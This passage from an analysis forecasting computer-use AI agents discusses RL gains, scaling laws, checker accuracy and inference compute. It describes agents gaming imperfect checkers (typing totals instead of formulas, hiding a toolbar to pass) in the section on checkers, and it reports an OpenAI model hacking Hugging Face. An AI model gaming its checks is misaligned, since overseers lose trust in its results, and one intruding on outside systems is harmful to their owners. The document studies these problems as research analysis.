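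The NorthCUA team uses these successes as examples for the model to imitate. A good supply of tasks and checkers therefore helps imitation as well as reinforcement learning, which affects how much credit each method should get.

### What Qwen-CUA gained

The final reinforcement-learning run for Qwen-CUA made 1,000 updates. Each used 128 tasks with 16 valid attempts per task, for a total of about two million valid attempts. The run took about five days on 512 GPUs, or roughly 61,440 GPU-hours.

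On tasks kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.734 before the run to 0.770 after 800 updates, then slipped to 0.762 by the end. The team chose the version from update 800 because it scored best on these same tasks, so 0.770 probably overstates the gain a little. The later slip may be noise, or the model may have already learned most of what it could from the training tasks.

The complete recipe was associated with a much larger difference in scores than the final run alone. Qwen-CUA scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3% for Qwen3.7, the team's general model. On OSWorld 2.0, binary completion was 18.5% for Qwen-CUA and 2.5% for Qwen3.7. In log-odds, the gap on OSWorld-Verified was 0.82, while the gain on held-out tasks during the final run was about 0.19.

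These two figures don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of everything else. They come from different tasks, and Qwen3.7 is a comparison model, not a recorded starting point for Qwen-CUA. Training also used recordings of people at work, demonstrations from stronger "teacher" models and several earlier rounds of training. In each round, the team found tasks its model still failed, collected better demonstrations of them, and trained a fresh model from the same intermediate version. Earlier reinforcement learning therefore influenced the final model mainly through the choice of training data.

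The team plots the model's scores across successive versions but warns against treating the slopes as controlled scaling results, because the teachers, demonstrations and practice tasks all changed between versions. A forecaster who extends the curve assumes that the team can keep improving all three at the same rate.

### The same score by two routes

*SCALECUA* and NorthCUA are useful to compare because both projects trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. The released version of Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, scores 41.8% on OSWorld. In *SCALECUA*, Lv and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI raised that to 68.7% using checkable practice tasks, ending with reinforcement learning on nearly 3,000 of them. NorthCUA's smallest model reached the same score before any reinforcement learning, by imitating a broad collection of more than 100,000 recorded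 attempts.

The exact match is a coincidence, and the NorthCUA agent was allowed 100 steps per task instead of 50. Still, most of the gain came from practice in one project and from imitation in the other, so how much reinforcement learning adds depends on what the developers have already done.

NorthCUA, published in November 2026, reports scores after each stage of training. The first stage teaches general use of software. The second is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates about 3,000 long, successful attempts averaging about 100 steps. The last stage is reinforcement learning.

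| Model | Released Qwen3.5 | After general training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OSWorld-Verified** | | | | |
| Nano (9 billion parameters) | 41.8% | 68.7% | 76.1% | 78.9% |
| Mini (35 billion) | 54.5% | 68.3% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| Pro (397 billion) | 62.2% | 75.8% | 85.9% | 88.6% |
| **OSWorld 2.0, binary** | | | | |
| Nano | not given | 0.9% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
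| Mini | not given | 2.8% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Pro | not given | 9.3% | 27.3% | 30.6% |

On OSWorld-Verified, reinforcement learning added two to three points, or 0.15 to 0.24 in log-odds, compared with 0.37 to 0.84 in log-odds from fine-tuning. Each reinforcement-learning gain is small enough to be partly chance, but the effect is probably real, because all three models improved and also gained 2.5 to 4.3 points on WebArena-Verified, a test of website tasks.

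On OSWorld 2.0, fine-tuning again produced the larger gain, nearly tripling Pro's binary score. Reinforcement learning raised all three models' partial scores by three to five points, but Mini finished no more workflows than before.

The gains may have been modest partly because the reinforcement-learning pool contained only about 2,000 tasks. The team also took these from tasks associated with the fine-tuning data, so the models had already learned from successful attempts at similar work. More varied practice might have helped more, but NorthCUA does not test this.

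*SCALECUA* has no comparable scores for each stage, but Lv and colleagues did test the finished system with parts removed. Without the generated tasks, the score fell to 43.9%, which they describe as the base model's score, although they give 41.8% elsewhere. This compares training with no training, so it can't show whether the generated tasks are better than other tasks.

A forecast should not assume that either the 27-point gain in *SCALECUA* or the two-to-three-point gains in NorthCUA will recur every year. The 27-point gain includes basic skills that a stronger model already has, while the smaller gains exclude the benefit of demonstrations that new tasks and checkers make possible. Training the same strong model on two sets of tasks, one several times larger than the other, would give a better estimate.

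### What more computation buys

If the model and the tasks stay the same, more reinforcement learning gives diminishing returns. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described the pattern with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after training with computation C, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

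For example, suppose a model starts at 40% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 50% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 40,000 and 58.8% after 160,000. The first fourfold increase in compute adds six points and the second adds less than three.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test different training methods. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They also found that the training method can change the performance ceiling. Using more precise numbers in one part of the calculation raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while many other popular changes only helped the model approach the same ceiling sooner.

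So even this repeatable driver includes one-time gains, such as the precision fix. A stronger base model also helps. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger model in these experiments matched a smaller one while using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation.

The experiments used mathematics and programming, where the model writes an answer and a program checks it. Computer use may follow a similar curve with different values. However, teams such as Qwen's keep changing the tasks, and each change could raise the ceiling, which makes the law hard to apply from one year to the next.

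It is also hard to predict a plateau from the early part of a training run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped law with a simpler one in which every doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well. When the experiment continued to 350 steps, nearly twice the computation, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler law, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-shaped law predicted. The forecasts worked well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning. Computer use involves a lot of planning, so forecasts for it deserve some caution even when they fit the early part of a run well.

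The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more pessimistic argument in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Using benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models, he found that developers typically needed 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much while answering. A tenfold increase in computation for reinforcement learning therefore improves results half as much as a tenfold increase while answering.

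Ord attributes the rapid early progress to the very small amounts that companies had been spending on reinforcement learning. For example, Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. A company in that position can increase reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it costs as much as pretraining. After that, each doubling is a major expense.

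For Qwen-CUA, a 100-fold increase over the final run would need 51,200 graphics processors for five days, which the largest AI companies could manage. A 10,000-fold increase would need about five million, which illustrates why Ord expects this kind of scaling to become impractical. The leading companies may already have scaled up much further than the Qwen team, though they don't publish comparable figures.

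Work from 2026 gives this argument mixed support. The small gains at the end of NorthCUA's training fit it, and so does the levelling-off in one of the runs by Cheng and colleagues. But Ord's estimate may not carry over to computer use. His original essay, *How well does RL scale*, attributes most of the gains to models learning to reason at greater length. Qwen-CUA scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified with about 3,600 output tokens per task, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.3% with about 21,800, so long reasoning can't be the only way to get a high score. Agents can also improve by learning where a setting is or by noticing that a click had no effect.

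Better methods can also get more training out of the same budget. Lv and colleagues made each training step 2.83 times as fast by changing how they divide long attempts into pieces.

### Practice takes time

An agent has to wait for real programs to open, save files and load pages. In *SCALECUA*, an average attempt took 540 seconds, even with a limit of 50 turns. Two million attempts of that length would take one computer about 35 years.

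Developers can run many virtual computers at once, so the number of machines may not be the main limit. The Qwen team had capacity for tens of thousands, but its final run used at most 2,000 at a time. Training also required 512 graphics processors to run and update the model, and half of them only generated attempts.

The time each attempt takes is harder to get around. Reinforcement learning works best when the attempts come from a recent version of the model, so the updates have to happen more or less in order. If each attempt took two hours and each update had to wait for the previous one, 1,000 updates would take 83 days. Extra machines would allow more attempts per update but wouldn't make any attempt shorter. The Qwen team lets its data lag behind the current model by up to four updates, which reduces the waiting but doesn't remove it.

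Qwen-CUA averaged 219 turns per task on OSWorld 2.0 and 14 on OSWorld-Verified, but its training stopped every attempt at 100 turns. The model therefore never practised a typical OSWorld 2.0 workflow from beginning to end in this run. Practice on full-length tasks might bring larger gains than the results so far suggest, but each attempt would take far more compute. A pass-or-fail reward also contains no more information after a two-hour attempt than after a two-minute one. Partial credit and saved phases help, but both require more checkers.

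### Checkers that reward the wrong thing

Writing practice tasks has become cheap. In *SCALECUA*, one language model proposes a task and its checker, a second reviews the wording and logic, and a third tries the task on a real virtual machine. An accepted task costs about a dollar and takes less than four minutes. More than 100 of these processes running in parallel can produce roughly 35,000 candidate tasks a day. By contrast, the students who built OSWorld spent nearly five hours per task.

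Good tasks are scarcer. The system produced more than 24,000 candidates, and fewer than 3,000 passed all the filters for the final reinforcement-learning pool. If each candidate cost a dollar, a usable task would cost about eight dollars, and 100,000 usable tasks would cost less than a million dollars, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large company.

The checkers' accuracy is a bigger concern. Experts who reviewed 160 attempts agreed with the checkers on 82.5% of them. The checkers rejected 17 of the 117 attempts that the experts considered successful and accepted 11 of the 43 that they considered failures. On OSWorld tasks, the checkers accepted 9 of 18 failures. The sample is small, but it suggests that a failed attempt has a fair chance of earning a reward.

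Random grading errors slow learning but don't send it in the wrong direction. In this sample, good attempts were rewarded 85% of the time and bad ones 26% of the time, so good work still earned more reward on average. Repeated errors are more dangerous because the agent can learn to exploit them. If a checker accepts any spreadsheet with the right total, whatever its formulas, the agent can learn to type in the total instead of calculating it. Each reward strengthens that habit, and the training score rises even though the agent hasn't improved.

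The NorthCUA team tries to catch this before training by testing each new checker on finished results whose correct verdicts the team already knows. Some are correct, some are incomplete, and others include changes to records that the agent should have left alone. This testing is worthwhile because a cruder Thunderbird checker, for example, that only looked for the button on the screen would have rewarded the agent for hiding the whole toolbar.

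There is little direct evidence of how often computer-use agents learn to exploit their checkers. *SCALECUA* audits the checkers for mistakes but does not measure whether the model came to rely on those mistakes. People could test for this by reviewing attempts that the checkers marked as successful, taken from the beginning and end of a training run. If the share of false successes grew, part of the recorded improvement would not be real.

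Many office tasks also have no simple checker. A program can confirm that a presentation has ten slides and the right figures, but it can't easily judge whether the presentation would persuade a customer. Language models can make such judgements, but then the agent learns to produce work that another model rates highly. Reinforcement learning may therefore improve agents faster at bookkeeping and data entry than at work that depends on taste.

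### Software the agent hasn't practised on

Developers can't build a practice copy of every program. In NorthCUA, an agent studies a real website, builds a local version and tests it, for example by checking that an edited title is still there after the page reloads. This works for common kinds of website, but a company's own payroll system may have rules that nobody outside the company knows. The value of more practice therefore depends on how well the skills carry over to programs that have no practice copy.

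Some results that look like transfer come from training on the same programs that appear in the test. *SCALECUA* scored 54.0% on ScienceBoard, a test with specialist scientific programs, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6. But Lv and colleagues had generated thousands of training tasks for those programs. They found almost no tasks copied from the test, so the result shows that the method works on scientific software, but not that the agent can handle programs it has never used. The same applies to OSWorld, where the training tasks covered all ten groups of applications in the test.

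Qwen-CUA offers better evidence. It scored 69.2% on MacAgentBench, which uses 25 Mac applications, compared with 57.1% for Qwen3.7. The team's description of its practice environments lists copies of websites and a range of desktop programs but doesn't mention Macs, so some of this gain probably reflects general skill. On Gym-Anything, a test with more than 200 applications, the score rose from 33.1% to 46.3%. That result is harder to interpret because the team used Gym-Anything's approach to build its own practice environments.

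Outside computer use, transfer has been unpredictable. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Training can also reduce the variety of methods a model uses. Over repeated attempts at each question, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different methods after reinforcement learning, down from 3.24. Less variety helps when the preferred method is right, but it could leave an agent with fewer alternatives when an unfamiliar program lacks the usual menu.

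12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. The training may have taught it new methods or made rare ones more common. If training mostly makes rare methods more common, how much an agent can improve through practice will depend heavily on what the base model already knows.

Agents can struggle with familiar software when they have to use it in new combinations. On WebArena-Verified, NorthCUA's largest model completed 76.3% of tasks that involved a single website, but only 35.4% (17 of 48) of those that involved several. The latter may also be harder for other reasons, such as their length. But office work often involves moving information between systems, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of programs.

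## Stronger base models

An agent using a company's payroll system for the first time has to rely on its base model's general ability with software. Developers can improve this ability without building any computer-use tasks. They can pretrain the model on more text, images and code, find more efficient training methods, make the model larger, or train it with reinforcement learning in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

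### How general ability reaches the screen

Suppose an agent has to file an expense claim on an unfamiliar website. A model trained on thousands of help pages can guess that a greyed-out "Submit" button means a required field is empty. It also needs good vision to notice the small red asterisk beside that field, and it has to plan ahead to collect the receipts first. If a click changes nothing, it should try something else.

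Long tasks also require memory. Qwen-CUA's harness drops old screenshots, so the agent can use an amount it read early in a task only if the model wrote it down and can find it again much later.

Some of these abilities have improved quickly. OpenAI reports that accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools rose from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. On a test of retrieving passages from texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, the score rose from 73.8% to 96.3%. Astra is also better at computer use, but these results can't show how much either ability contributed. Cropping had already raised GPT-5.5's score on ScreenSpot-Pro to 87.9%, so part of the gain in clicking accuracy replaces help that harnesses used to provide.

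In July 2025, XLANG Lab, the team behind OSWorld, concluded that better general training would probably help computer-use agents "even without any computer-use specific purpose". On the repaired test, GPT-4o had scored about 5%, while o3, a reasoning model, had scored 23.0%. The two models had similar pretraining losses, so o3's reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are more likely causes of the gap. The lab also cited Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 43.9%, but this is weaker evidence because Anthropic had been building computer use into its models since 2024. In the same announcement, the lab attributed the leading models' success mainly to large collections of recorded human work.

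General ability alone doesn't make a model good at computer use. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 20.7% and GPT-5.2 at 8.6%, which is below the older o3. Both figures apparently come from another developer's internal runs, and an unsuitable harness may have held the models back. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026), which announces a small computer-use model, reports 76.2% for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro. General ability is unlikely to have grown that much between neighbouring versions, so computer-use training or a better set-up probably let the newer model use abilities that the older one largely had.

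In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist similarly argues that, across AI, other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining (Pachocki, 2026). If so, computer-use training should achieve more when developers start with a stronger base model.

### The same training on a larger model

The Qwen team came close to testing this by applying its computer-use recipe to two models of different sizes. Qwen-CUA has 397 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, and Qwen-CUA-Max has more than a trillion. Both saw only screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard.

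| | Qwen-CUA | Qwen-CUA-Max | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 86.2% | 87.6% | 0.12 |
| OSWorld 2.0, binary | 18.5% | 21.2% | 0.17 |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial | 48.4% | 53.3% | 0.20 |

These gains are small, about five more tasks out of 360 on the older test and three more workflows out of 108 on the newer one, and either difference could be due to chance. But all three scores rose, and the larger model also wrote 45% less text per task on OSWorld 2.0 while taking almost as many turns.

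The comparison isn't fully controlled. *Qwen-CUA* gives the reinforcement-learning settings only for the smaller model and doesn't describe how the two models' pretraining differed. The effect attributed to size therefore includes the effect of any extra data and computation the larger model received.

NorthCUA's three models cover a wider range of sizes. The largest has 44 times as many parameters as the smallest, and after the same stages of training it completed 30.6% of OSWorld 2.0's workflows, compared with 13.0% for the smallest. That is a gain of 1.08 in log-odds, or about 0.66 for every tenfold increase in size, compared with 0.42 or less for the Qwen result.

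If those rates applied to Claude Fable 5.1, making the model ten times larger would raise its binary score on OSWorld 2.0 from 41.7% to between 52% and 58%. That improvement would be useful but very expensive, so size alone is unlikely to have produced the recent rise in scores.

### Why the older test shows so little improvement

Percentages flatten out near the top of a test, so a gain of 0.5 in log-odds takes an agent at 86% only to 91%.

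Broken tasks compress the scores further. Qwen-CUA-Max's 1.4-point gain on OSWorld-Verified is 0.12 in log-odds if a perfect agent could score 100%, 0.19 if broken tasks limit a perfect agent to 95%, and 0.29 if they limit it to 92%. Nobody knows the exact limit, so scores in the high eighties are weak evidence of how much a model has improved.

Yutori lists both Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0% on the older test, OSWorld-Verified, but their partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 are 33.8% and 62.6%. Although the developers used different set-ups, a gap of almost 29 points is too large to dismiss. A forecaster who looked only at the older test would have considered the two models equally capable.

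### From one release to the next

OSWorld 2.0 is therefore the better test for comparing generations of models. The table uses partial scores from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), OpenAI, and runs by the benchmark team and Snorkel AI.

| Older and newer model | Older score | Newer score | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 49.1% | 49.3% | Nothing known: both sent one action at a time |
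| Claude Opus 4.8 and 5 | 54.8% | 68.3% | Different testers; both batched actions |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.5% | 62.7% | Different testers; highest reasoning setting went from "xhigh" to "max" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 65.7% | 72.6% | Same offline tasks; best result at any reasoning setting |
| Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 | 22.1% | 58.3% | Tool setting not given for Kimi K3 |

The first row shows how a difference in test setup can inflate a leaderboard gap. Yutori's list puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 54.8%, almost six points above Claude Opus 4.7, but only the newer model could batch its actions in those runs. When neither model could batch, their scores were almost the same. Opus 4.8 still finished five more workflows than Opus 4.7 in that comparison, raising binary completion from 13.9% to 18.5%, so the release may have brought some progress that partial scores don't reflect.

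Differences in set-up probably can't explain the larger gains in the later rows. Claude Opus 5 scored 13.5 points higher than its predecessor under nearly the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 6.9 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI tested both on the same tasks.

But releases differ in more than their pretraining. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and also mentions targeted training for professional software. Comparing releases therefore measures the combined effect of everything the company changed. That is often enough to predict the next release, provided the company keeps improving each part at a similar rate, but not to estimate what would happen if one part stopped improving.

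### Small models that compete with large ones

A model with 27 billion parameters can compete with the best commercial systems, so size isn't decisive. Navigator n2, which Yutori released in August 2026, scored 65.2% on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit. Claude Fable 5 scored 66.1%, and Qwen-CUA, with almost 15 times as many parameters as n2, scored 48.4%. Yutori's announcement gives no binary score, so n2 may finish fewer workflows than its partial score suggests.

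Other models of the same size make the cause clearer. Qwen reports 56.2% on OSWorld-Verified for Qwen3.5-27B, its general 27-billion-parameter model. Featherless AI's *UI-Mate-27B* gives 77.0% for Tencent's computer-use model.

| Model with 27 billion parameters | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, general model | 56.2% | not given |
| UI-Mate-27B | 77.0% | not given |
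| CUA-Master | 80.2% | 36.9% |
| Navigator n2 | 85.3% | 65.2% |

Training and tools probably explain the 28-point gap between CUA-Master and n2 on OSWorld 2.0, since size can't. Yutori generated more than 10,000 tasks across hundreds of applications in two months, using computer-use agents to explore each program and look for faults in the checkers. The team first trains the model to imitate successful work, then uses reinforcement learning. Once the model can reliably solve a task, the team moves that task into the imitation data and uses harder tasks for reinforcement learning.

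Yutori also trained n2 to switch between the screen, a command line and short programs, and to summarise its own history on long tasks. Qwen-CUA used only the screen in its main tests, so n2's lead partly reflects its wider choice of tools.

Larger models still seem to perform better when the training recipe is the same. Tencent's *UI-Mate-9B* scores 66.2% on OSWorld-Verified, about 11 points below the 27-billion-parameter version. The NorthCUA results also suggest that size helps. A small model with excellent training can beat a large one with ordinary training, but the large model would probably improve with better training too.

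Parameter counts can also be misleading. Qwen-CUA is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. If n2 uses all 27 billion of its parameters, it does more computation per token than Qwen-CUA.

Part of small models' success may also come from large ones. Qwen-CUA learned partly from demonstrations by stronger "teacher" models. Yutori doesn't name n2's base model or the source of its demonstrations, so a larger model may have helped train it. If so, progress in large models would still matter to companies that sell only small agents.

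Newer base models also perform better for their size. Qwen3.5-9B scored 41.8% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly more than the 38.1% that Wizwand lists for the older Qwen3-VL-235B, with about a twenty-sixth of the parameters. A company that builds small agents can therefore get a better starting point by waiting for the next generation of base models.

### More computation and better algorithms

This kind of improvement is called algorithmic efficiency. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train today, developers could match it with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two.

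Developers usually use the savings to train stronger models. If a company triples its training computation while its methods become six times as efficient, its effective computation grows 18-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the better methods account for 62% of that growth. If the company then stopped increasing its training computation, effective computation would keep growing at 62% of the earlier rate, as long as its methods kept improving at the same pace.

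The sixfold figure is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023–2025, while an older estimate for 2012–2023 was about threefold a year. The higher estimate includes training after pretraining and measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, so it is more relevant to small models such as n2 than to the next record score.

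Anthropic's experience supports the view that methods matter more than raw computation. In December 2026, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning.

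"Most" allows for exceptions, and the forum user Vladimir_Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more computation. Fable 5.1 has the highest binary score among the named models on OSWorld 2.0, so the best computer-use results may depend more on computation than Anthropic's typical releases do. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test new methods.

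OpenAI's data on pretraining show no sign of a plateau either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14%. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads the same data as rare evidence from inside a leading company that pretraining still works.

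This evidence is indirect for computer use. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own program code, which may be a good guide to the performance of agents that write scripts but a weaker guide to how well agents read a crowded screen. No published curve relates pretraining loss to OSWorld 2.0 scores.

### The case for a slowdown

Methods may improve more slowly if computation grows more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that companies may be unable to sustain the current growth rate of computation until 2030. In their model, spending on computation also pays for the experiments that produce new algorithms, so the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of computation. If computation grew at half the rate, a time horizon that had doubled every six months would take a year to double.

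This contradicts the simple calculation above, in which algorithms would keep improving at full speed without more computation. There is good reason to take the objection seriously, because many new methods help large training runs far more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an invented example, the mixture-of-experts design saves about 10% in a small run but makes a much larger run four times as efficient. Without larger runs, companies would miss part of the benefit of such methods.

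Whitfill and colleagues' model also assumes that AI will not speed up its own development enough to offset slower growth in computation. Evidence from 2026 makes that assumption less safe. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. According to that summary, the company's roughly twofold acceleration could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and found no strong diminishing returns.

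The forum user nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. Its acceleration would then be a one-time change, so forecasters shouldn't expect the speed to double again, but progress would continue at the new, faster rate.

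Pretraining loss has a floor, because some text is impossible to predict. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list not knowing this floor among the difficulties of using perplexity as a measure. Nobody can tell from the loss curve how close current models are to it.

Companies may also slow down by choice. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI decided to slow frontier development in August 2026, after one of its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Pachocki has since proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and stay within them until they can monitor their models better. The effect on releases looks modest so far, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within three months.

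Base-model progress is unlikely to halt suddenly in the next few months, because stronger models already exist. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published loss curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's general capability measure. Anthropic hasn't published that model's computer-use scores and may decide not to release the model. Beyond that generation, the pace of progress depends more on whether computation keeps growing and on how much research AI can do itself.

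## More computation while the agent works

An agent can also improve without a stronger base model by reasoning for longer before each action, taking more steps, or attempting the whole task several times and submitting the best result. All three require more inference compute, which is the computation an agent uses while it works on a task. Developers can buy more of it every year to keep improving agents, but the returns shrink quickly.

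### More steps

Raising the step limit helps only agents that would otherwise run out of steps. An agent that needs 40 actions to fill in a form will fail under a limit of 15, even if every click is accurate. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 increased o3's score from 9.1% to 23.0% in XLANG Lab's runs.

The benefit of allowing more steps can run out early. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), the model PC Agent-E did better on Windows tasks when the limit rose from 15 steps to 30, but slightly worse at 50. The extra steps may have given it time to spoil finished work, though the slight decline could also be chance. By August 2026, Qwen-CUA needed an average of 14 turns on OSWorld-Verified, so raising the usual limit of 100 would hardly help it.

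OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks, and there the limit still matters for some agents. Yutori lists these partial scores:

| Agent | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, batched | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Navigator n2, batched | 45.5% | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action at a time | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action at a time | 20.0% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

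At 150 steps, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 26 points, but at 500 steps the two are almost level. In the *OSWORLD 2.0* runs, GPT-5.5 averaged 95 turns per task and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318. The lower limit therefore stopped Claude Opus 4.7 in the middle of many tasks, while GPT-5.5 had usually ended its attempt already. GPT-5.5's binary completion doesn't rise with the limit because more steps can't help once it has mistakenly treated a task as finished.

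### Longer reasoning

Before each action, a model can write out its reasoning about questions such as which of two receipts matches the bank record or why the last click changed nothing. Developers control the amount of reasoning with an effort setting and measure it in output tokens, the pieces of text a model produces.

*Qwen-CUA* compared two settings for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified. The model scored 80.0% with about 3,600 output tokens per task and 83.3% with about 21,800. The second budget is about six times the first, or 2.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 1.3 points. At that rate, reaching 90% would take around 800,000 tokens for a task that a person does in about two minutes. The measured gain is uncertain because 3.3 points is only about 12 tasks out of 360.

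Qwen-CUA scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on this test with a smaller budget, so Claude's lower score was probably due mostly to insufficient training on this kind of task rather than too little computation during the test.

OSWorld 2.0 tested each model at several effort settings. GPT-5.5 reached 13% to 14% binary completion with about 37,000 output tokens per task, and all the Claude models scored lower with that many tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 kept improving and reached 20.6%, but it needed about 224,000 tokens per task. OSWorld 2.0 estimates that each further point takes 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 3,000 per point for GPT-5.5's first 13 or 14.

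That estimate compares different models, so it combines the effects of longer reasoning and a better model. The same problem weakens the team's conclusion that extra inference compute brings partial credit rather than completed tasks. Between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a sixfold increase in tokens went with a larger rise in binary completion (7.6 points) than in partial completion (5.3 points).

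Comparing long and short attempts by the same agent is also a poor way to measure the effect of reasoning. Qwen-CUA averaged about 245,000 tokens on all OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but only 161,000 on those where it earned any credit. Its complete failures were therefore much longer on average, probably because a stuck agent keeps writing.

Reasoning can't supply a fact the agent hasn't looked up, and long pauses do harm when the screen is changing, as it does in six of the 108 tasks. Agents also do little to correct their mistakes. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of every model's activity in the benchmark team's analysis. An agent that used more of its budget for checking might get better returns than these curves suggest.

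The flat curves give some support to Steelman Labs' view that larger models and more tokens are a dead end, but only to the claim about tokens alone. A larger model can score higher while producing fewer tokens, as Qwen-CUA-Max did.

### Ten attempts and one judge

An agent that fails a task once may succeed the next time. The difficulty is to recognise the successful attempt without access to the benchmark's marking script. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, first released as *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, used a language model as the judge. Their method has three stages:

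1. The agent attempts the task ten times, each time on a fresh copy of the same virtual machine.
2. For every action, a model compares the screenshots from before and after and writes down what changed. For clicks it also gets a marker at the click's position and an enlarged view of that area, which helps it notice a "Save" button that didn't respond.
3. The judge reads the ten descriptions side by side, together with the first and last screenshots, and picks one attempt.

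GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness averaged 62.6% on OSWorld with a single attempt and reached 69.9% with multiple attempts. Using five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5 gave 72.6%.

Choosing well depended on comparing the attempts side by side. When another judge marked ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini separately, the chosen attempts scored 50.4%, barely above the average of 49.8%. When the side-by-side judge picked from the same attempts, its choices scored 60.2%.

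The published figures also show how much room this method has. Some of GPT-5's ten attempts succeeded and others failed on 159 of the 361 tasks, and the judge picked a success in 78.4% of these. Combined with the overall score of 69.9%, this implies the following split:

| Result of the ten attempts | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | about 128 | 35% |
| Some succeeded | 159 | 44% |
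| All failed | about 74 | 21% |

A random choice would have found a success in about 62% of the mixed cases. A perfect judge would have raised the overall score only to 79%, because the remaining tasks had no successful attempt to choose. Some of those tasks may have been faulty. When people reviewed the judge's apparent mistakes, they put its accuracy on the mixed cases at 92.8%, so the marking script had rejected a good deal of correct work.

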